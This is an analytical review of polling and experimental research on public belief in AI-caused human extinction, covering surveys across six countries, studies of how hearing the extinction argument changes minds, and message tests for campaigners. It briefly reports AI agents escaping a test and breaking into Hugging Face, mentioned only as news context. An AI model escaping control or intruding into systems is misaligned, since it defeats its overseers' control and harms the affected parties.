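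Rethink Priorities got a far smaller number when it asked people to choose the most likely cause of extinction. 4% named AI. In the same poll, 22% considered it at least moderately likely that AI would end humanity within 50 years, so the 4% figure is not the share who thought AI could do so. Most of that 22% evidently thought another cause was more likely.

The 4% figure is also more than three years old. Nuclear war still led in August 2025, when 55% of respondents to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) included it among up to three likely causes of extinction. But that survey was taken before agents escaped from a test, and AI may no longer rank as low as it did in 2023.

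### Why some people disagree

Much of the resistance also seems to come from people who think other problems are more urgent. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, then categorized the reasons they gave for their answers. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason was that other problems should come first. Fewer flatly rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

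A poll that records only "disagree" combines two groups of people. Some put climate change or nuclear war ahead of AI but may still think AI is dangerous, and may support testing and licensing as long as nobody asks them to rank AI above everything else. Others think machines could not end humanity, and a conversation with them needs to cover how machines could. The statement was open to the first objection because it made a claim about priorities as well as danger.

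Lack of experience with AI may be another reason people disagree, though the evidence is mixed. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This is the opposite of what Chilson's theory of technology panics would predict. But few people used AI often in 2023, and those who did may have been younger or read more about it. People who never used AI were also less concerned about some other threats, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with AI.

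In a June 2025 YouGov poll, 51% of weekly AI users expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 27% expected a negative one. But someone who finds a chatbot useful at work may still worry about what later AI systems will do, so neither enthusiasm nor regular use is good evidence that a person doubts AI could end humanity.

### People using AI, or AI acting alone

People who say that AI threatens humanity may be thinking of humans misusing it rather than AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% had no opinion. The poll came out three weeks after Coxon's warning and two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, when autonomous agents were getting unusually heavy publicity.

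Quinnipiac's figure of a third understates how many Americans fear AI acting alone, because the poll asked for the greater of two concerns and many people have both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey, conducted from 16 to 18 September, that asked 2,051 adults about the two dangers separately. Most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others.

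Neither survey asked specifically about extinction in these questions. "Harm to humanity" could mean fraud, surveillance, or a war fought with autonomous weapons. Human misuse includes many things that have already happened, so it would be surprising if fewer people worried about it. The answers still help interpret the totals. Many of the 63% of Americans who see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity are probably thinking about what a terrorist or a government might do with it.

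This fear is reasonable, but a voter who has it might want her own country to build superintelligence first, and so support a race that Yudkowsky and Soares think would kill everyone.

### Support for a pause

Public First also asked Americans to choose between two positions on advanced AI. While 48% said AI was already "good enough" and companies should pause development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted companies to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 22% did not know. Among both Trump and Kamala Harris voters, more favoured a pause than continued development, although Trump voters were more evenly split.

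Since 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity and only 48% chose a pause, at least 15% saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. Some may have thought a pause would not work, or that China would ignore it. Each option also included a reason, so people who wanted a pause but did not think AI was good enough yet had to accept a statement they partly disagreed with to choose it.

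When pollsters offer a milder option than a pause, many people choose it. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, while 47% wanted companies to slow down. CBS News also found very few people who wanted to stop AI completely. The 48% in the Politico poll therefore probably includes many who would have chosen "slow down" if the poll had offered it.

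Attaching conditions to a pause can raise support for it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Just under two-thirds wanted to hold back advanced AI until its developers had proved it safe. Politico's later figure of 48% is not evidence that support for a pause fell, because the two surveys asked about different things. A delay until AI is proved safe is easy to support, since hardly anyone wants companies to release an unsafe machine.

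### Britain, France and other countries

Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries the same questions on the same three days, which makes its comparison between countries much more reliable than a comparison of separate polls. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, between 55% and 65% of people in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 22% and 33% thought the risk was very small or non-existent.

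The French result was close to the American one. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* (2026) reports that 62.3% of French respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity: 12.2% thought it almost certain, 23.5% saw a significant risk and 26.6% saw a moderate one. Only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried. The belief is therefore not limited to the United States, though the coverage people had just seen was largely about American companies.

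Americans were more likely than people in the other countries to answer "almost certain". The American figure was 17% and the six-country average was 12%, so the other five must have averaged about 11%. Americans may have read more about Coxon, or they may be more willing to choose the end of a scale. Some also belong to religious traditions that expect the world to end anyway, though the poll didn't test that explanation.

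Support for a pause in AI development varied less between countries. 72news.ru gives figures of 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany. It presents these as the shares of people who see a danger from AI, but they match the pause figures that Clubic and Irtafax give. Spain had the largest share who wanted development to continue, at 39.8%. Each country's figure has a margin of error of 2.2 points, so a difference between two countries could easily be due to chance unless it exceeds about 3.1 points. Britain was therefore more favourable to a pause than Germany, but the difference between Britain and France is too small to show that Britain was more favourable.

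The results from Spain weakly support the idea that familiarity with AI reduces worry. Spain was the only one of the six countries where fewer than a third of adults rarely or never used AI, and its people were among the least worried. But Germans were also less worried, and at least a third of them rarely or never used it. Two countries out of six are too few to show whether familiarity reduces worry, particularly since heavy users in the United States were the more worried group in 2023.

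The clearest national difference appeared when Public First asked whether people would accept their country falling behind competitors in return for safer and more responsible AI. About 53% of Britons and Canadians would. The French split almost evenly, with 42.6% willing to fall behind and 40.2% wanting to keep up even if that meant taking risks. French men were much more likely than French women to want to keep up, by 50.3% to 31%. France has Mistral, a serious competitor to the American companies, which may make falling behind seem like a bigger loss. About 48% of the French supported a pause in the abstract, but fewer did when the question mentioned falling behind.

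### Whether belief grew after September 2026

YouGov's repeated question is the best guide to how opinion has changed, because its wording stays the same. In April 2023, 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. The figure fell to 43% that November and 36% in late 2024, then was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for the June poll. For a change between two polls of that size, the margin is √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points. The ten-point fall from April 2023 to late 2024 is well above that, so concern almost certainly dropped. The rise in the spring of 2025 is barely above it. YouGov's panel is opt-in, which makes these margins less dependable, but if the panel exaggerates concern by the same amount each time, the change between polls is unaffected.

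Concern about extinction reached an early peak in April 2023, when nearly half of Americans said they were concerned. The month before, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and an open letter signed by well-known researchers had called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. Concern fell as the news turned to other subjects. It rose again in the first half of 2025, before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, so the book cannot have caused that increase. People were turning against AI more generally. The share who expected it to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and worry about extinction may have risen as part of that shift.

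This history also bears on the disagreement over why the years before 2026 were quiet. ControlAI thinks people had not heard the argument for extinction risk. Perhaps they had not, but by 2023 many were already uneasy about the possibility, whether they got the idea from scientists or from *The Terminator*.

There is less evidence after September 2026, because Public First and Quinnipiac published totals without earlier answers to the same question for comparison. Two YouGov headlines suggest that concern about AI in general is rising: *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), on a poll taken between 18 and 21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, from the same month. But people can become more worried about AI because of jobs or power bills without thinking more about extinction.

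YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares concern about extinction in 2023 with concern in September 2026. The share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about a quarter of adults and nobody else's views changed, the national figure would rise by nearly 5 points. But the comparison covers three years, so some of the increase may have come well before Coxon resigned.

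Quinnipiac's one before-and-after comparison shows almost no change. At the end of September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in its March poll. This counts against the idea that September changed how Americans felt about AI in every respect. Fear of extinction could still have risen, since people can become more worried about a catastrophe without changing their view of AI's everyday effects.

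On this evidence, Americans were probably more worried about extinction in the autumn of 2026 than at the low point in late 2024. We don't yet know how much of the increase came from September. YouGov could largely answer this with national totals for its old question from just before 8 September, the weeks after it, and the following spring. The spring figures would show whether the alarm faded as it did after 2023. Samples of about 2,200, twice the size of June 2025's, would reduce the margin of error on a change to 4 points.

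The Argument could do the same for likelihood by repeating the question it asked more than 3,000 voters three months before the resignation. With a second sample of that size, it could detect a change of about three points. A rise in both series would mean that people had become more convinced as well as more anxious. If only YouGov's rose, the events of September would have made people more anxious without persuading many more of them that extinction is likely.

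## What hearing the extinction argument does to people

Researchers have used articles, headlines, videos and a public lecture to test whether the argument that AI could cause human extinction makes people more worried, as ControlAI expects, or dismissive and defensive, as Trippenbach and colleagues expect. Some have also checked whether people who hear it care less about present harms.

In studies that question the same people before and after they hear the extinction argument, most give much the same answer both times. Those who change mostly become more worried, and they don't seem to care less about present harms as a result. But this evidence covers only the first few minutes after people hear the argument, and hardly anyone has checked what they think a month later.

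### Asking people whether they changed

The most dramatic results come from a small pilot study, *Effective AI Outreach*, in which Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic risk. One text reported what experts fear, and another told a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. The average participant spent three minutes on the whole survey, including the reading. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

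Wilson asked people after they had read the text whether it had affected their concern, but he had not asked how concerned they were beforehand, and people remember their earlier opinions badly. Someone who was already worried and liked the text may tick "slightly more concerned" to show agreement with it. There was also one option for less concerned, one for no change and three for more concerned, so a person who ticked a box at random would have had a 60% chance of counting as persuaded. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, a group he thanks for putting up with months of talk about AI risk.

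For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the research group AI Impacts asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or a substantial loss of human power, then asked again after each person had read one argument. About 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise was 1.3 percentage points.

Even that small rise might be due to chance. If the people who changed their estimates were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 would occur about 7% of the time. Some of the changes were also accidental, because many people used a slider and could not easily find their earlier number again. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for persuasiveness and then lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

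AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, claiming only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates. So how compelling people find an argument is a poor guide to whether it changed their minds.

In an earlier round with about 40 people, by contrast, 21 lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument, and thinks this explains the fall. The sample was tiny, but the result should worry campaigners, since people outside a survey usually hear both sides.

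### Before and after a video or a lecture

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, found a much larger rise. In *Paper Summary*, Otto (2023) reports on 500 Americans and Dutch people who each watched or read one of ten real media items, including a CNN segment and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles.

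A CNN segment is more vivid than a paragraph of argument, which may explain part of the gap between 6.8 points and 1.3. But the Observatory had no control group. People who give an estimate, watch a film about AI ending humanity and immediately get the same question can guess which answer the researchers hope for, and some will give it.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views, and found that it hardly does. They also gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other large-scale harms. Afterwards, these readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers barely changed. It was unclear whether they became more likely to think humans could lose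 control of AI, which is surprising given what they had read. However, the researchers asked different questions about safety testing and loss of control before and after the reading, so those results may partly reflect the questions.

The longest exposure was an evening event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience anonymously at the start and end of the event.

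About 180 people came and 89 answered both surveys. Of those 89, only four were undergraduates, half worked outside academia and 13 were retired. The main question was how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

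The share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. Agreement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%.

People who knew least about the subject moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
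| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

ControlAI would expect this pattern, but the numbers are small. The 60% in the top row is nine people, and the 20% in the bottom row is two. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the lecture, when people who had just changed their minds might decide they had known very little before.

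People with long experience of AI may already think companies are nowhere near building superintelligence, and an hour-long lecture on what it would do does little to address that objection. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk, and one answered that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all".

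The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a lecture on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them already agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 59% of the American public agreed. People who attend such a lecture are probably more open to its argument than those who don't, so a typical voter would not necessarily move by 6 points.

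The study also had no control group. Some people may have raised their answers out of politeness to the speaker, who was one of the researchers, or because spending an hour thinking about any danger makes it feel closer. Forty people answered the first survey but have no matching second one, and if some of them left because they were unimpressed, the average rise is too high. Kestin and Soares could have dealt with the control problem by randomly choosing half of the people who signed up to answer both surveys before hearing the talk.

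### When some people read nothing

Control groups solve most of these problems. Johanna's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, is the most direct test of whether fear makes people defensive. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI catastrophe. One focused on the danger, another on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

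The frightening article raised people's sense of existential risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% chose the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to choose the bottom. This suggests that blunt warnings don't make most people shut the subject out, since that should have moved more of them to the bottom. Readers found the frightening article less credible than the hopeful one, so they resisted it somewhat, but not enough to cancel its effect.

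All three articles raised support for a federal regulator, and the frightening one raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks. This is some evidence against the idea that the argument makes people tune out, although it concerns their intentions, not their actions. Johanna calls the work "highly imperfect" and admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. Because there was only one article for each tone, the differences between the articles' effects may also come from something other than fear or hope.

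A larger experiment shows that readers can become more wary of AI without hearing about extinction. In May 2024, American researchers surveyed 3,165 people from an opt-in panel. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, and others read one on its risks, such as serious errors, surveillance and pupils who never learn to write. A control group read only a definition of AI.

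On a seven-point scale, the article about risks lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for jobs, health care, education, safety and quality of life by 0.80 points, while the article about benefits raised them by 0.40. The risk article increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, and the benefit article did not reduce it. The risk article also lowered people's faith in science to solve problems without creating new ones by 0.22 points, a drawback that campaigners rarely mention.

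These effects may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip. The control group ended up with 1,330 people and the other two groups with fewer than 900 each, so the article groups may have lost impatient people whom the control group kept. The length of the text probably matters too. In an earlier experiment, 55% of people who saw a single sentence warning that AI could "spell the end of humanity" supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who saw no message.

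### Whether fear of extinction crowds out present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the largest and most careful of these studies. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, with no one taking part twice.

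Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read a set of five news headlines with their opening lines. One set presented AI as a catastrophic danger, another covered present problems such as bias and misinformation, and the third covered AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that the writing quality would be the same across the three sets.

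Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each one. They later realised that this question mixed up different things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

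The catastrophe headlines modestly increased belief in catastrophe. They raised ratings on the five-point version of the capability question by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. A rise of 0.25 would result if one reader in four moved up one point and the rest did not change their ratings.

If catastrophe distracts people from present harms, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for present harms. Hoes and Gilardi compared those ratings with the control group's:

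| Question about present harms | Date | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
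| Impact if they happen | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a result seriously when its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three or four of those tests would fall below 0.05 by chance even if every effect were zero, so they adjusted the p-values upwards to allow for the number of tests.

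Six of the seven effects are positive, including the only one that clearly passes the adjusted test. Reading about catastrophe seems, if anything, to make people slightly more suspicious of AI in general.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly misses the threshold and is the best evidence for the distraction charge. The larger June experiment did not replicate the fall, so it was probably due to chance. But half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so the experiment would be worth repeating in Britain.

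Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* presented this as people worrying more about the present, which goes a little beyond the ratings. Bias and misinformation already exist, so even someone very worried about catastrophe should rate them as likelier. More surprisingly, participants thought catastrophic risks and present harms would be about equally significant if they occurred, which suggests that many gave both a high score without comparing them.

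Hoes and Gilardi's participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away. Nobody argued with them or explained how AI could escape control. A committed activist who has spent years on one danger may well dismiss the other. The experiments also provide little evidence about newspapers and parliaments. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to research funding and regulators' attention. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument but now thinks he was wrong about individuals. He also sees little sign of distraction among campaign groups, because those worried about present harms and those worried about catastrophe have often benefited from each other's work.

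The experiments also don't show whether more people would listen to a campaign that started with present harms, as Trippenbach and colleagues expect. Tests that rank messages against each other provide more direct evidence on this.

### Which results deserve most weight

Hoes and Gilardi deserve the most weight on how people respond immediately after reading, because they used control groups, set their hypotheses in advance and repeated the experiment. Johanna's dissertation comes next because, although smaller and less rigorous, it gave people whole articles about catastrophe and asked about their policy views as well as their beliefs. The experiment with articles on benefits and risks had more participants than the dissertation, but it did not test extinction, and its dropout rates differed between groups.

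AI Impacts randomly assigned its arguments, including the one about music, so it could in principle separate the effect of an argument's content from the effect of reading anything. But with roughly 45 people for each argument, it could detect only very large differences. The Observatory, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all measured change without an untreated group, so an unknown part of the change they found may come from politeness or from answering twice. The Harvard event also had the least typical audience. Wilson's pilot is the weakest evidence, since it shows only that people who finished a short text were willing to say it had affected them.

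### Whether the effect lasts

None of these researchers went back to their participants weeks later. Otto mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but the Observatory did not measure this itself.

Newer evidence on other subjects is less encouraging. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes experiments in which people held typed conversations with an AI system or a human persuader. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, about 14% of AI's original effect on opinions remained, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, neither AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. If the Observatory's 6.8-point rise faded as much as AI's effect on opinions did, about one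 point would remain.

King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* reports that expert commentary on AI's benefits or risks still affected people's views days later. Those views were about the use of AI in government, which is less frightening than extinction and which people had probably thought about less.

Surveys of the public give a rough idea of what years of repeated exposure might do. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports five surveys of about 300 Americans each, which asked for three events that could cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. In December 2022, 7% of people named AI, rising to 12% in April 2023, 15% a year later, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, after the summer of 2026. The last rise is larger than the margin of error of about 7 points.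 Participants came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, so "US public" in the title is too broad.

YouGov's measure of concern fell over part of the same period, between April 2023 and late 2024. The two series use different questions and samples, but both could be right if people remember the idea after they stop feeling alarmed by it. Neither can show that hearing the argument caused the changes, because AI also became far more capable over those years.

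An experiment could settle whether the effect lasts. Researchers would ask a random sample of adults about several dangers, then randomly assign them to read about extinction risk, present harms from AI, or something unrelated of the same length. A fourth group would read the extinction argument and the best reply to it, since AI Impacts' small first round suggests that a reply can undo the effect. A fifth would get a new extinction article every month, which is closer to how people follow the news.

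The researchers would question half of each group straight after they read the article, then ask everyone the same questions after one month and after six. The later questions would come in the middle of a survey on other subjects, so that fewer people would connect them with the article. Comparing the two halves would show whether people stick to their first answer to seem consistent. The survey would cover concern about present harms at every stage and end with a real petition. Social Change Lab used one in a British trial of 3,467 adults, and more than a quarter signed, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026).

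The study would have to be large. Suppose the standard deviation of people's estimates, a measure of how widely they differ, is 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With n people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is

1.96 × 25 × √(2/n).

With 1,000 people per group, the margin of error is 2.2 points, which would hide an effect that had shrunk to one point. Getting the margin down to one point takes about 4,800 people per group, and even then the researchers would miss a true one-point effect half the time. The answers people gave at the start help because researchers can use them to subtract differences that existed before anyone read anything. Researchers would also need to check who drops out. If the most frightened readers stop answering surveys, the group will look calmer than it is.

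If the extinction readers were still more worried than the control group after six months, that would support ControlAI's position, especially if more of them had also signed the petition. If the difference had lasted only among people who got an article every month, one big burst of publicity would help campaigners much less than steady coverage. If the extinction readers ended up less worried than people who had read about something else, that would support Trippenbach and colleagues' theory of defensiveness.

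## Which messages and messengers do best in tests

Testing whether a message has a lasting effect takes months and thousands of participants, so campaigners mostly rely on quicker tests that compare messages. In the largest such test on AI risk, messages about jobs and children beat messages about extinction. In focus groups the following summer, though, listeners found catastrophe much more believable when a script described a real incident instead of quoting the heads of AI companies.

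### How a MaxDiff test works

Trippenbach and colleagues based their advice to start with everyday harms partly on a maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff) test. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans from five online panels random sets of four messages. People picked the most and least compelling message in each set. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

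Ordinary rating scales are poor at comparing messages because many people give high marks to everything. If someone gives five out of five to both a message about jobs and a message about children, researchers can't tell which is stronger. In MaxDiff, people have to pick the best and worst messages from a set. With four messages, those two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, because the best beats the other three and the middle two beat the worst, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown.

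Each person answered 15 questions with four messages in each, which makes 60 showings. With 18 messages, each person saw each message 60 / 18 = 3.3 times on average, and the whole sample saw it about 3,540 times. The simplest way to score a message is

(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown.

Suppose a message was shown 3,540 times, and people chose it as best 1,240 times and as worst 530 times. Its score is (1,240 − 530) / 3,540, or about +0.20. Scores range from −1 to +1. If everyone picked at random, each message would be chosen as best a quarter of the time and as worst a quarter of the time, so it would score about zero.

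A score of zero can mean either that hardly anyone picked the message as best or worst, or that many people picked it as best and equally many as worst. A campaigner would want to know which, since a divisive message can still be useful with the right audience.

MaxDiff is robust to the careless respondents who distort ordinary polls. Someone who clicks at random picks each message as best about as often as worst, which pulls all the scores towards zero without favouring any message.

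### Jobs and children first, extinction last

Trippenbach and colleagues averaged the scores of the three messages on each theme. Jobs scored highest, children also scored very well, and weapons of mass destruction had a modest score. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as least persuasive, and extinction scored lowest.

The mental health result shows how much one message can affect a theme's average. One of the theme's three messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme, while the other two averaged about zero. If those two scored exactly zero and the therapist message scored −0.30, the theme would average −0.10, and someone reading only the averages would conclude that Americans do not care much about AI and mental health.

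The same could have happened to the extinction theme. With 3,540 showings per message, chance moves a score by only a few hundredths, so the main uncertainty is whether three sentences fairly represent everything a campaigner might say about extinction. This is less of a concern for the children theme, because its three messages got similar scores.

Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health than others did. The over-65s, particularly those with adult children, were the keenest on messages about jobs and children. Women favoured the messages about children more than men did, and that theme still came second among people without children. These subgroups are small, so the exact order of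 themes within any of them is uncertain.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security raised this theme's scores. These messages concern human misuse of AI, one of the two routes to extinction, and they did noticeably better than messages about the other route, AI acting alone. This fits with polls in which more people fear human misuse than fear AI acting alone.

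Jobs ranked first, but the same researchers' focus groups suggest that the message may be less effective at getting people to call their representative. Participants cared a great deal about work but rarely saw it as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. When the groups discussed children, they kept returning to teenagers who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, deaths that are harder to see as the victim's own responsibility.

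The jobs theme has probably not weakened since the MaxDiff test. In March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that 79% worried the government had no plan for whole industries losing their workers, and that voters regard AI and the cost of living as a single threat. The extinction theme could have gained more, however, because the test took place nine months before the break-in at Hugging Face became known and almost eleven months before Coxon resigned.

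### Last place does not mean no effect

MaxDiff scores are relative. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the average score over all the messages is always zero, and some theme has to come last even if people find every message persuasive. Two respondents who prefer the 18 messages in the same order will give identical answers, even if one would sign a petition after reading any of them and the other would sign after none.

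The test also had no control group, so it can't show whether the extinction messages made anybody more or less willing to act. Johanna's experiment and Hoes and Gilardi's had control groups, and in both, reading about catastrophe made people somewhat more worried about it. These findings are compatible with the test's results, because a message can affect people and still be less effective than another.

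Choosing a message as the most compelling is also very different from acting on it, or even from changing one's mind, as the AI Impacts study showed with its dummy argument about music. Trippenbach and colleagues could have tested whether a message led people to act by showing each respondent one message at the end of the survey and then offering them a real petition to sign.

The ranking is most useful for deciding what to say first to a stranger who may stop listening after ten seconds. It gives much less reason to leave extinction out of a longer conversation.

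### Messages about who gains

Messages about inequality perform differently in tests that let people agree with as many statements as they like. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, American voters said whether they agreed with statements by well-known people. One of the two statements with the highest net agreement (the share who agree minus the share who disagree) was that AI works against the working man and is installing "a rich and powerful elite". The investor Marc Andreessen's claim that AI may be the best thing our civilisation has ever created, and that developing it is a moral obligation, did far worse, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing.

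Stone (2026), in *The UK AI Compass*, found something similar in a YouGov survey of 2,911 British adults from December 2025. Of those surveyed, 68% thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. Presenting regulation as a way to rein in billionaires was the only frame in the survey that appealed both to Greens on the left and to supporters of Reform UK on the populist right.

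Yet inequality was one of the weaker themes in the MaxDiff test. Perhaps people agree that the rich will gain but have heard it so often that it no longer makes them want to act. The wording may also matter, since "inequality" describes a condition, while a statement about a powerful elite gives listeners someone to blame. No test has yet compared the two wordings.

### Dial tests with conservatives and liberals

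In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which sentences they like or dislike. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of tests, the first on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

The script for the first round said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, the full story of the Hugging Face break-in came out, and Engagious replaced the appeal to the executives with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophe had sounded like conjecture or fearmongering in July, but in August both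 conservatives and liberals found it plausible.

Engagious concluded that one sequence works with men and women of both ideologies:

1. Problems people have now, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. A problem that is just emerging, with OpenAI's agents as the example.
3. Future dangers, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, or AI itself threatens humans.
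4. Specific rules that the government should make.

The fourth part had six rules. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, and companies would need to report worrying incidents and have a "kill switch" for a crisis. The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would get more say over data centres.

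Conservatives accepted these rules grudgingly. They preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals also liked the measures, but some expected companies to flout them or officials to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators.

In the first round, participants supported the rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This suggests that campaigners can win support for testing and incident reports without persuading anyone that AI could kill everyone, which favours the harms-first approach. But the rules did not include a pause or a ban, which would be much more demanding. The closest thing to support for either came from conservative men who feared that American rules would not bind China. Most of them wanted a binding international agreement, as MIRI and ControlAI do.

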